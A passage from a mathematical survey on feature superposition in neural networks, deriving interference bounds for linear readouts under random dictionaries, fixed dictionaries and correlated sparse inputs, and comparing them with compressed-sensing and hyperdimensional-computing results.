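
An adversary who knows the dictionary can build a bad input by activating the features that overlap most with one readout, as Edmonds described. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* that the interference from such an input grows in proportion to k in a random dictionary.

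The overlaps with a fixed readout behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. When m is much larger than k, the k largest of m such draws are each roughly √(2 ln(m/k)) standard deviations above zero. Because they are all positive, they add up to an interference of about k·√(2 ln(m/k)/d). The table compares this with the typical interference from a random support, for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions with every active feature at value 1.

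| Active features | Typical interference, random support | Interference, support chosen against one readout | Coherence bound kμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 6.2 | 11 |

Ten well-chosen features can push an inactive feature's readout past a threshold of 1/2. In each row, the coherence bound is less than twice the largest interference that an actual input can produce.

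Li and colleagues prove their result for a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features. For each pair, the layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with the sum of the two feature directions and compares the result to a threshold of 3/2. When log k is small compared with log m, the layer is correct on every k-sparse input if d is at least some constant times k² log m, and it fails on some input if d is below a smaller constant times k² log m. Both statements hold with probability tending to 1 over the draw of the dictionary. The failing input activates one feature of a pair, leaves the other inactive, and adds the k − 1 features that align best with the sum. The dimension this layer needs is therefore k² log m up to a constant factor. The general lower bound still allows for a better dictionary that needs fewer dimensions by a factor of log k.

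### What a nonlinear decoder can do

The k² scaling of d comes from reading each feature with one inner product. Storing the features requires far fewer dimensions. A classical theorem of compressed sensing, which Garg and colleagues use for comparison, shows that for d of order k log(m/k) there are dictionaries from which a decoder can recover every k-sparse vector exactly. The decoder finds the vector x′ of feature values that satisfies Wx′ = h and has the smallest sum of absolute values.

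The restricted isometry property is sufficient for this to work. It requires W to nearly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Two different k-sparse inputs differ by such a vector, so W can't map them to the same activation vector. According to Vompa, recovery works and tolerates some noise if squared lengths change by a fraction less than √2 − 1, or about 41%. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability when d is of order k log(m/k).

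A nonlinear decoder can succeed on the adversary's input even though an inner product fails. The readout of feature i is large because each of the k active features overlaps with wᵢ. But the decoder has to find a small set of features that together reproduce h, and the k active features already do this exactly, so adding feature i would not improve the reconstruction.

This greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed. For typical non-negative inputs, Li and colleagues give a requirement of about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, which is about 1,800 for a hundred active features out of a million. A guarantee for every input needs a larger constant, but the requirement still grows linearly in k, apart from the logarithm. Such guarantees are hard to check. Shi and colleagues note that when m is much larger than d, a proof that relies only on coherence can't certify more than about √d active features,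 even for these decoders.

### Why one layer is not enough

Practical decoders of this kind work in rounds. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the feature whose direction best matches the activation vector, removes the contribution of the features found so far, and repeats the search on what remains. Iterative soft thresholding keeps an estimate x̂ of all the feature values. Each round takes the inner products of the feature directions with the remainder h − Wx̂, uses them to correct the whole estimate, and shrinks every value towards zero.

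One network layer can carry out only a single round. Each neuron depends on h through one inner product, so the lower bound for thresholds applies to it. To subtract the interference on feature i, the neuron would need estimates of the other active features, which are available only after an earlier round.

This limit affects sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary from activation vectors. A standard sparse autoencoder estimates the feature values with one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder falls short of optimal recovery in a setting where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and raises the question of which decoding algorithms could scale to tens of millions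 of features.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) measured the gap on data with known features. An iterative decoder that solved a separate optimisation problem for each input reached nearly perfect recovery once d passed a threshold proportional to k log(m/k). Sparse autoencoders levelled off at scores of 0.2 to 0.5 out of 1, however many dimensions they had. Running the iterative decoder on a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder did not close the gap, so the one-step encoder is not the only cause. The learned directions were probably poor as well.

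Extra rounds also give mixed results on real networks. Vompa added them to a sparse autoencoder with 32 active features per input. On CLIP, an image model, 16 rounds raised the share of explained variance from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the same change left the explained variance at 99.9%. Replacing the language model's activations with the reconstruction increased its prediction loss by 0.10 without the extra rounds, by 0.13 with them, and by 0.04 with 32 steps of matching pursuit. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit removes first.

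A deep network could in principle spread the rounds over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such iterative decoders. If trained models do so, they could use features that no single linear readout recovers accurately, though Vompa calls this speculative. Garg and colleagues leave open how much even a two-layer decoder would gain.

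## Bounds when the feature directions are drawn at random

The k² requirement arises because one dictionary has to handle every sparse input, including inputs chosen to defeat it. If the dictionary is instead drawn at random, independently of a fixed input, the same inner-product readouts need only on the order of k log m dimensions. Vompa proves this with an explicit constant.

### The derivation

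Fix an input with k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. Then draw the m feature directions independently, with every direction in d-dimensional space equally likely. The readout of feature i differs from the true value by the interference

Iᵢ = Σ xⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩

where the sum runs over the active features j other than i.

If wᵢ is fixed, the other directions are still independent and uniform, so the overlaps Uⱼ = ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d. The interference is the sum of these overlaps, weighted by the feature values.

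The next step shows that each overlap U is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. The usual tool is the expected value of e^(λU) for a number λ, which becomes large if U has heavy tails. The odd powers of U have mean zero by symmetry, and the even powers satisfy

E[U²ʳ] = 1·3·…·(2r−1) / (d(d+2)…(d+2r−2)) ≤ (2r)! / (2ʳ r! dʳ)

Substituting these into the power series for e^(λU) gives

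E[e^(λU)] ≤ 1 + Σᵣ (1/r!)·(λ²/2d)ʳ = e^(λ²/(2d))

A normal variable with mean zero and variance 1/d has exactly this expected value.

Because the overlaps are independent, the expected value of e^(λIᵢ) is a product with one factor per active feature. It is at most e^(λ²Σxⱼ²/(2d)), and since no value exceeds 1 in size, this is at most e^(λ²k/(2d)). Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its expected value divided by that level. Applied to e^(λIᵢ), it gives

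P(Iᵢ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λε + λ²k/(2d))

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = dε/k, where it equals e^(−dε²/(2k)). Large negative interference is equally likely, so

P(|Iᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−dε²/(2k))

This is a form of Hoeffding's inequality for sub-Gaussian terms. The more familiar form for bounded terms would be useless here because it uses only the fact that an overlap can't exceed 1, so the resulting bound wouldn't depend on d. Vompa computes the moments by hand because the textbook sub-Gaussian version leaves the constant in the exponent unspecified. For k = 1, the result is the same as the bound for the overlap of two random directions.

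The bound is the same for every wᵢ, so it also holds when wᵢ is random. By the union bound, the probability that any of the m readouts is off by ε or more is at most 2m·e^(−dε²/(2k)). This is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

The m readouts share the same directions and so depend on one another, but the union bound does not need independence.

### A worked comparison

If k = 32 features are active out of m = 1,000,000, with a tolerance of ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01, then 2k/ε² is 256 and ln(2m/δ) is 19.1. Their product is about 4,900, so that many dimensions are enough.

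For a random dictionary, a coherence-based guarantee for every input needs k²(4 ln m + 2 ln(1/δ))/ε² dimensions. This is 4,096 × 64.5, or about 264,000, which is 54 times as many as the new bound needs. In 4,096 dimensions, with the same tolerance and failure probability, the new bound allows 26 active features, compared with three under the coherence argument.

The required dimension d is most sensitive to the tolerance ε, since halving ε quadruples d. Increasing the number of features a thousandfold, to a billion, adds only about 1,800 dimensions. Lowering δ from 1% to one in a million adds about 2,400.

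### Where the proof uses each assumption

| Assumption | Use in the proof | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions are independent of one another | Makes the expected value of e^(λIᵢ) a product | Overlaps can share a sign and add up |
| Directions are uniform on the sphere | Gives each overlap mean zero and the tail of a normal variable with variance 1/d | With an average overlap of 0.02, 32 active features already contribute about 0.64 |
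| Directions have length 1 | Makes feature i contribute exactly xᵢ to its own readout | The readout has a further error of xᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² − 1) |
| The input is independent of the dictionary | Keeps the directions random once the input is known | Someone can choose the features that overlap most with wᵢ |
| Values are at most 1 in size | Bounds Σxⱼ² by k | The sum of squares replaces k |

The same bound holds for some non-uniform distributions. For example, vectors whose coordinates are independently +1/√d or −1/√d satisfy the same inequality for e^(λU).

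The last row shows that the number of active features matters only through the sum of their squared values. One feature with value 10 causes as much interference as a hundred features with value 1, and a thousand features with value 0.1 cause only as much as ten features with value 1. This matters for language models, where Vompa found a few very large feature values.

The proof makes no assumption about which features occur together or how their values are distributed. The features may be strongly correlated, and all the values may be positive, because the random signs come from the overlaps. The proof no longer applies if correlations between features influence the directions, as they can during training.

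### Added noise

Activation vectors may also contain more than the dictionary's features. Vompa models the rest as a noise vector z, so that h = Wx + z. The coordinates of z are independent of one another and of everything else, with mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails of scale σ. Each readout then has an additional error ⟨wᵢ, z⟩. Since wᵢ has length 1, the size of this error depends on σ but not on the dimension d.

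The theorem reserves a fraction α of the tolerance for noise and leaves the rest for interference. The requirement on d becomes

d ≥ 2k / ((1−α)²ε²) · ln(2m/δ₁)

and σ may be at most a constant times αε/√(ln(2m/δ₂)), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the failure probabilities allotted to interference and noise. If noise gets half of the tolerance and half of the 1% failure probability in the example above, the requirement rises from 4,900 to about 20,300 dimensions. For normally distributed noise, σ can then be about 0.04. That is as large as a typical coordinate of Wx, so the noise vector may be as long as the signal itself.

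A fixed split is wasteful, because interference and noise rarely both reach their limits with the same sign. Vompa points out that their variances add. For normal noise, the same proof applied to the sum of the two errors gives the condition

k/d + σ² ≤ ε² / (2 ln(2m/δ))

With σ = 0.04, about 6,400 dimensions are enough.

Adversarial noise is far more damaging than random noise, and *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) treats the two separately. An adversary can shift a readout by 1/2 by adding a vector of length 1/2 along the feature's direction, while the random noise in the example has a length of more than 5.

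### How tight the bound is

Vompa compared the theory with simulated random dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions. Each input had 2 to 24 active features, chosen at random and all with value 1, and the tolerance ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. To keep sampling error low, it analysed only the settings with at least 100 failures, so the lowest failure rate in the comparison is 0.25%.

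The predicted failure rate in these tests came from treating the interference as exactly normal and then taking the union bound, which gives a sharper estimate than the Hoeffding bound. As failures became rarer, the measured rate converged to this estimate, except for inputs with two active features. In that case the two readouts have the same error, so they fail together and the union bound counts one event twice. Results were similar for directions with random signs, normal coordinates and the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. The simulations support the mathematics for random dictionaries, but they did not use weights from a trained network.

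In the worked example, the bound guarantees a failure probability of at most 1% in 4,900 dimensions, while the normal estimate is about 0.07%. By the normal estimate, a 1% failure probability still requires 4,200 dimensions. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, a bound that greatly overstates the failure probability overstates the required dimension only slightly.

A theorem by Li and colleagues implies that the leading constant in the Hoeffding bound for ε = 1/2 is the best possible. The theorem assumes that the directions have independent normal coordinates, the support is random and every active feature has value 1. It gives the dimension at which a layer of thresholds switches from almost always making some mistake to almost always recovering every feature. With all thresholds at 1/2, the switch happens near 8k ln m when k and m/k are large. The Hoeffding bound is 8k ln(2m/δ), which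 has the same leading constant.

Moving the threshold helps more than improving the proof. Among a million features, the inactive ones vastly outnumber the active ones, so the largest interference is likely to be on an inactive feature. A threshold closer to 1 allows for this. With the best common threshold, Li and colleagues find that the switch happens near

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m−k)))²

In the worked example, the two formulas give about 3,500 dimensions with thresholds at 1/2 and about 2,000 with the best threshold, which is near 2/3.

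Using the largest overlap instead of the typical one would lose the whole advantage. For the bound c√k·μ from Edmonds to cover all m readouts, c must grow like √(log m), which raises the required number of dimensions to order k(log m)². In the worked example, that is about 270,000, slightly more than the coherence argument needs to cover every input.

### The same bound in hyperdimensional computing

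The k log m scaling is older than the study of superposition in neural networks. Hyperdimensional computing represents each symbol by a random high-dimensional vector and a set of symbols by the sum of their vectors. To test whether a symbol belongs to the set, one takes the inner product of its vector with the sum and compares the result with a threshold. This representation is the linear feature model with feature values of 0 and 1.

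Thomas and colleagues consider random-sign vectors and a set of k symbols fixed in advance. They show that the probability that any symbol outside the set has interference of ε or more is at most 2m·e^(−dε²/(2k)), the same bound as above. Vompa's version also allows feature values other than 0 and 1 and treats noise and interference together.

*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) gives an even older bound, which it attributes to Tony Plate. This bound requires about 8(k+1) ln(m/δ) dimensions, or 4,860 in the worked example. Gallant and Okaywe's own estimates are lower. For 1,000 active symbols and a million others, with a 1% chance of error, they calculate 90,000 dimensions, while Plate's bound gives 148,000. They use a normal approximation and count an error only when an inactive symbol's readout exceeds an active one's. Interference must then close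 a gap of 1 between two readouts, whereas a fixed threshold at 1/2 fails once one readout is off by 1/2.

*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) derives the same scaling from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Applying the lemma only to the feature directions bounds a readout's error by a sum of k pairwise errors. The paper also applies it to the input vector x, which shows that a random projection preserves the inner product of x with each feature's coordinate axis, up to an error proportional to the length of x. That length is at most √k, so an error of ε requires a relative precision of ε/√k and a dimension of order k ln(m/δ)/ε². The journal version (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2026) proves that order k log(m/δ) dimensions are enough even after rounding every coordinate of the sum to +1 or −1.

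### One input, most inputs and every input

The theorem's guarantee holds for each input separately, which is weaker than a guarantee for every input at once. For any given input, at most a fraction δ of dictionaries get some readout wrong by ε or more. But different inputs can fail on different dictionaries, so there may be no dictionary that works for every input. In the worked example, nearly every dictionary fails on some input, because in 4,900 dimensions the 32 features that overlap most with a given direction typically produce an interference of about 2 in its readout, four times the tolerance.

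Thomas and colleagues state that random dictionaries can decode every set of k symbols only if k is much smaller than √d, but that for a set fixed in advance, k can grow in proportion to d, apart from a logarithmic factor. The k log m bound therefore does not contradict the k² lower bound. Shi and colleagues also note that the k² bound concerns uniform error and implies little about average accuracy.

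The theorem does imply something about a single dictionary when the inputs are random. Draw inputs from any distribution that does not depend on the dictionary, and let f(W) be the fraction of inputs on which dictionary W fails. Averaged over dictionaries, f(W) is at most δ, because each column of the table contributes at most δ and the order of averaging makes no difference. Markov's inequality then gives, for any η above zero,

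P(f(W) ≥ η) ≤ δ/η

For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, at least 90% of dictionaries fail on fewer than 10% of inputs, which is a weak guarantee. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.001, at least 99.9% of dictionaries fail on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, and the required number of dimensions rises only from 4,900 to about 7,250.

A dictionary can also handle every input on a finite list, as long as the list does not depend on the dictionary. For N inputs, the union bound covers mN readouts, so

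d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2mN/δ)

A list of a trillion inputs needs about 12,000 dimensions in the worked example.

The list can even contain every possible support. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵⁶ ways to choose 32 active features from a million, for which the formula gives about 97,000 dimensions if all active values are 1. The same number is enough for values between 0 and 1, because interference is largest when each active value is either 0 or 1. The logarithm of the number of supports is roughly k ln(m/k) + k, and the formula multiplies it by k, so the required dimension again scales as k². The table compares the three requirements for ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and a million features with values between 0 and 1.

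| Active features | One input fixed in advance | Every input, by counting supports | Every input, from coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| 32 | 4,900 | 97,000 | 264,000 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 830,000 | 2.6 million |

Counting the possible supports (sets of active features) gives a better guarantee that holds for all inputs than coherence does, but with 100 active features this guarantee still requires almost as many dimensions as there are features.

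Even if 99.9% of random dictionaries fail on very few inputs, a trained network's dictionary could be among the other 0.1%. Ruling that out requires calculating with the dictionary's actual overlaps and treating only the inputs as random.

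## Bounds when the directions are fixed and the inputs are random

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a bound on interference for a fixed dictionary and random inputs whose features switch on independently. The bound depends on only three properties of the dictionary: the length of its shortest direction, its coherence μ, and its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

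### Cancelling the average interference

In this model, each of the m features xⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average number of active features is k = pm. The interference on feature i is Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼxⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. The average interference is p Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ.

This average can be far from zero. Suppose every direction has a component of 0.1 along one common axis and is otherwise random. The average overlap is then 0.01, and 24 active features raise every readout by about 0.24. A constant shift does no harm if a bias removes it, so the theorem uses the bias

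bᵢ = −½‖wᵢ‖² − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ

Adding bᵢ to the readout gives

‖wᵢ‖²(xᵢ − ½) + Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − p)

The first term is ½‖wᵢ‖² when feature i is active and −½‖wᵢ‖² when it is not. Zᵢ is the interference minus its average. If |Zᵢ| < ½‖wᵢ‖² for every i, a ReLU gives a positive output for exactly the active features.

The bias depends on p, so it fits only inputs with about as many active features as assumed. With the common axis above, an input with 100 active features raises the readouts by 1.0, but a bias set for 24 active features removes only 0.24.

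### The Bernstein bound

Zᵢ is a sum of independent terms with mean zero. For such a sum, with variance at most V and no term larger than M in size, Bernstein's inequality states that

P(|Z| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t²/2) / (V + Mt/3))

Here no term exceeds μ. The variance of Zᵢ is p(1 − p) Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ². Including j = i makes the sum of squares equal to ‖Wᵀwᵢ‖², which is at most ‖W‖²‖wᵢ‖², so V can be p‖W‖²‖wᵢ‖². Setting t = ½‖wᵢ‖² gives

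P(|Zᵢ| ≥ ½‖wᵢ‖²) ≤ 2 exp(−(‖wᵢ‖²/8) / (p‖W‖² + μ/6))

Let α be the squared length of the shortest direction and let L = ln(2m/δ). By the union bound, all m readouts end up on the correct side of zero with probability at least 1 − δ if

p ≤ (1/‖W‖²) · (α/(8L) − μ/6)

For unit vectors, the theorem also shows that twice the ReLU output is within ε of the true value for every feature if α/(8L) is replaced with ε²/(8L) and μ/6 with εμ/6.

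### The spectral norm and near-tight frames

For unit vectors, ‖W‖² is the largest of the d eigenvalues that add up to m in the derivation of the Welch bound, so it is at least m/d, with equality for a tight frame. In that case the condition becomes

k ≤ d · (1/(8L) − μ/6)

If μ is much smaller than 1/log m, the second term is negligible and k can be about d/(8L), which is of order d/log m. A guarantee for every sparse input allows k to be only about √d. A tight frame achieves the larger k because the squared overlaps in each row of its Gram matrix sum to m/d − 1, which makes the variance of the interference slightly less than k/d. Random directions gave the same variance in the previous section.

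The spectral norm can greatly overstate this variance. With 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, a tight frame has ‖W‖² = 24. If every direction has a component of 0.1 along a common axis, ‖W‖² is at least 1,000, since that axis alone contributes 100,000 × 0.1². The theorem then allows about one fortieth as many active features. Yet the sum of squared overlaps in a typical row rises only from 24 to 34, because each wᵢ has only a small component along the common axis.

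A different readout vector can reduce the row's contribution further. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, consider every readout vector whose inner product with wᵢ is 1. The smallest possible sum of squared inner products with the other directions is 1/hᵢ − 1, where

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

is the leverage of feature i. The leverages always add up to d, so the average sum of squares over all features is at least m/d − 1, and it attains this minimum only if all leverages are equal. Random dictionaries came within 0.05% of the minimum, while 40 released dictionaries and weight matrices from trained models were between 0.6% and 20% above it.

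### Average-case results in compressed sensing

Results of this form existed in compressed sensing long before the study of superposition. In *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, Candès and Plan (2008) considered a fixed matrix with unit columns and inputs with a uniformly random support and random signs for the active values. They proved that the lasso, a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input, is accurate for most such inputs. Their theorem requires the same two conditions as above, apart from the constants: μ must be at most a constant times 1/log m, and k must be at most a constant times m/(‖W‖² log m).

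Most small sets of directions can be nearly orthogonal even when some sets are not. The statistical restricted isometry property therefore relaxes the restricted isometry property by requiring near-orthogonality for most sets of k directions instead of all of them. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) credits this definition essentially to Joel Tropp.

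For inner-product readouts, the closest predecessor is one-step thresholding, which compares each readout to a threshold. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour analysed it for a fixed matrix in *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010), using the average coherence as well as μ. The average coherence is the largest value of |Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ|/(m − 1) over all features i. They need it because the method has no separate bias for each feature, and the average interference can be as large as k times the average coherence. The bias of Ivanitskiy and colleagues removes this average interference.

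Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011), in *Two are better than one*, extended the analysis to noisy measurements and gave explicit constants. Their theorem requires μ ≤ 1/(164 ln m) and k ≤ m/((37e)²‖W‖² ln m). For m = 100,000 and d = 4,096, the first condition requires a coherence below 0.0005, about thirty times smaller than the Welch bound, so no dictionary of this size satisfies it. The second would allow at most 0.035 active features. They point out that 164 is not optimal. These theorems are best read as statements about growth rates, and numerical guarantees need the smaller constants of the newer proof.

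### A test at realistic size

If d = 4,096, m = 100,000 and δ = 1%, then L = 16.8 and 1/(8L) = 0.0074. An equiangular tight frame of this size would have μ = 0.0153, so the condition gives k ≤ 4,096 × (0.0074 − 0.0026), or about 20 active features on average. This case is idealised because no real equiangular tight frame of this size exists. Apart from two special sizes, a real equiangular tight frame with more than d directions must have an odd integer for 1/μ, and here 1/μ is 65.4.

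Even in this ideal case, the allowed p is positive only if ε is above 0.34. The bound can therefore guarantee that we correctly identify which features are active, but not that we recover their values to within 0.2.

A random dictionary of the same size has a coherence of about 0.10, so μ/6 is about 0.017. This is larger than 0.0074, which makes the allowed p negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing, however rarely the features are active. At this m and δ, the theorem gives no guarantee for any coherence above 0.045.

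The term Mt/3 in Bernstein's inequality makes the bound too weak, even when p is very small. As p approaches zero, the bound for one readout approaches 2 exp(−(1/8)/(0.10/6)), or about 0.0011. A union bound over 100,000 readouts then gives about 110, but a useful bound has to be below 0.01.

More dimensions would eventually solve this, because the coherence of random directions falls as d grows. Candès and Plan remark that random matrices satisfy their coherence condition unless the dimension is "ridiculously small", of order (log m)³. For m = 100,000, (ln m)³ is about 1,500. But with the constants in the Bernstein bound, a random dictionary needs about 21,000 dimensions before the theorem allows any active features.

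### A bound that uses the whole row

The dictionary itself is not at fault, since a bound that uses all the overlaps in a row gives a useful guarantee. For any λ > 0, one term of Zᵢ satisfies

E[e^(λaᵢⱼ(xⱼ − p))] = e^(−λpaᵢⱼ) · (1 + p(e^(λaᵢⱼ) − 1)) ≤ exp(p(e^(λaᵢⱼ) − 1 − λaᵢⱼ))

because 1 + y ≤ e^y. Independence lets us multiply these factors, and Markov's inequality then gives the Chernoff bound

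P(Zᵢ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + p Σⱼ≠ᵢ (e^(λaᵢⱼ) − 1 − λaᵢⱼ))

Reversing the sign of every overlap gives the bound for large negative values. We can choose the best λ for each row and each sign, then add up the 2m probabilities.

Bernstein's inequality follows from the same expression when |aᵢⱼ|ʳ is replaced by μʳ⁻²aᵢⱼ² for every r above 2 in the power series of the exponential. This treats the row as if its whole sum of squares came from overlaps of size μ. For a random dictionary of this size, the sum of squares is 24, so the row would contain about 2,400 overlaps of 0.10. A typical row has none that large, and only about 140 of its 100,000 overlaps exceed 0.05.

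For random directions, the average of e^(λaᵢⱼ) over a row is close to e^(λ²/(2d)), so the exponent becomes −λt + k(e^(λ²/(2d)) − 1). With d = 4,096, m = 100,000 and t = ½, the largest k that keeps the total failure probability below δ = 1% is about 24, at λ ≈ 57. The table compares the methods for the same d, m and δ. The Chernoff figure for the equiangular frame assumes that each row has equally many positive and negative overlaps.

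| Dictionary | Coherence | Average number active, Bernstein | Average number active, Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equiangular tight frame (hypothetical) | 0.015 | 20 | 29 |
| Random directions | 0.10 | none | 24 |

Most of the gain comes from using all the overlaps in each row. Bennett's inequality is sharper than Bernstein's, but it also uses only the variance and the largest term. Given the exact variance of each row, it allows about three active features in the random dictionary. Replacing μ in Bernstein's inequality with each row's largest overlap would not help either, since that overlap is typically about 0.07, still above 0.045.

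The formula for randomly drawn directions in the previous section allows 30 active features at the same size, compared with an average of 24 here, because the number of active features is now random too. When the average is 24, inputs with about 36 active features contribute most to the Chernoff calculation. If exactly k features are active on every input, the whole-row calculation also gives 30. The Chernoff bound therefore allows nearly as many active features for one known dictionary as the random-directions theorem does, provided the inputs follow the model.

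### Features that occur together

Real features do not switch on independently. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the feature values, whose entry Σⱼₗ is the covariance of xⱼ and xₗ. The variance of the interference on feature i is

Var(Iᵢ) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ² Var(xⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ₗ aᵢⱼaᵢₗ Cov(xⱼ, xₗ)

where j and l in the second sum both differ from i. Under independence the second sum is zero. It is positive when features that occur together have overlaps of the same sign with feature i.

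In a small example, four features are each active on 10% of inputs, and each has an overlap of magnitude 0.1 with feature i.

| How the four features switch on | Signs of the overlaps | Standard deviation of the interference | Chance that it reaches 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | all positive | 0.06 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always together | all positive | 0.12 | 1 in 10 |
| Always together | two positive, two negative | 0 | 0 |
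| Never two at once | all positive | 0.05 | 0 |

When features switch on together, the standard deviation of the interference only doubles, but the largest interference becomes a thousand times more likely. A bound that must hold for 100,000 readouts depends on how likely such rare events are.

The same calculation works for larger groups. Suppose the features form groups of g, with all features in a group on or off together, and every overlap with feature i has size a. If the overlaps within each group share a sign, the variance is about gka², or g times its value under independence. When g equals k, a typical input has one active group, and the typical interference is ka, which grows in proportion to k as in the worst case. For k = 100 and a = 1/64 this is 1.6, compared with 0.16 for independent features. In general, the variance is at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ times the row's sum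 of squared overlaps. That eigenvalue is p(1 − p) for independent features and gp(1 − p) for groups.

If the groups are independent, the Chernoff bound still applies with each group treated as a single feature whose overlap is the sum of its members' overlaps. The next table gives the average number of active features allowed at the same d, m and δ, counting interference only from groups other than feature i's own. In the last column, every overlap has size 1/64, and half of the groups have positive overlaps.

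| Features per group | Random overlaps | Overlaps of one sign within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 28 |
| 4 | 14 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | less than 1 |

Grouping features weakens the bound even when the overlaps have random signs, because the number of active features then varies more from input to input. Compressed sensing has a corresponding theory for nonlinear decoders. *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (2013) studies supports made of whole blocks of columns, with the blocks chosen uniformly at random.

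Training can produce the unfavourable signs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. These overlaps can help. If the feature values vary in at most d independent ways, the interference on feature i in the best linear autoencoder is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, after subtracting averages. The directions are shorter than 1, and the interference supplies the missing part of the signal.

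The variance formula can't distinguish this helpful interference from the harmful kind. For features with values 0 and 1, we can compare the average interference on feature i when it is active and when it is inactive:

E[Iᵢ | xᵢ = 1] − E[Iᵢ | xᵢ = 0] = Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Var(xᵢ)

If the overlaps have the same signs as the covariances, this difference is positive and widens the average gap between active and inactive readouts. Suppose five related features each overlap with feature i by 0.1, and each is active 60% of the time when feature i is active and 10% otherwise. The average gap grows from 1 to 1.25. But when all five are active without feature i, they raise its readout by 0.5. A network tuned to common combinations can therefore do well on average but still make errors on unusual ones.

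Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, studies features that exclude one another. The model starts with independent features and discards every support that contains two directions with an overlap above a cut-off μ₀. This makes the features dependent, so the proof considers them one at a time. Given the earlier choices, each feature is active with probability at most its original p, and Freedman's inequality, a version of Bernstein's inequality for such sequences, applies. With high probability, the active directions are close to orthogonal when the expected support size is of order d/log m, even if the dictionary contains nearly identical directions.

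This result concerns only the active directions, so it doesn't bound the inner-product readouts of inactive features. If two features are never active together but have an overlap of 0.9, the inactive one still has a readout near 0.9 whenever the other is active. The constants are also large. At the size used here, with a tight frame and a 1% failure probability, the theorem covers at most about five active features and requires a cut-off below 0.009, about half the typical overlap.

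### Unequal frequencies and features that are almost always active

If each feature j is active independently with its own probability pⱼ, the derivation barely changes. The variance of the interference becomes Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)aᵢⱼ², and pⱼ moves inside the sum in the Chernoff bound. For a given average number of active features, unequal frequencies do not raise the variance unless the frequent features also have large overlaps. In the random dictionary with 24 active features, the variance is about 0.006. One feature that is active on 20% of inputs and has an overlap of 0.1 adds 0.0016, more than a quarter of that total.

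Ruetz and Schnass (2020), in *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, prove average-case theorems in which the largest value of Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼaᵢⱼ² over all rows replaces the spectral norm. They tested this on image patches of 4,096 pixels, compressed to 512 numbers by one of two matrices. The first matrix had lower coherence than the second (0.89 against 0.98), but the square root of its largest frequency-weighted row sum was higher (3.80 against 0.84). A decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each patch had an average squared error of 0.18 with the first matrix and 0.06 with the second. The patches were only approximately sparse, so the theorem did not strictly apply, but the matrix with the smaller weighted sum still gave the lower error, despite its higher coherence.

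They also derive the readout vectors that minimise the total frequency-weighted interference. For feature i, the vector is (WPWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, rescaled to have inner product 1 with wᵢ, where P is the diagonal matrix of feature frequencies. Compared with the readout in the leverage calculation above, this one allows more interference from rare features to reduce interference from common ones.

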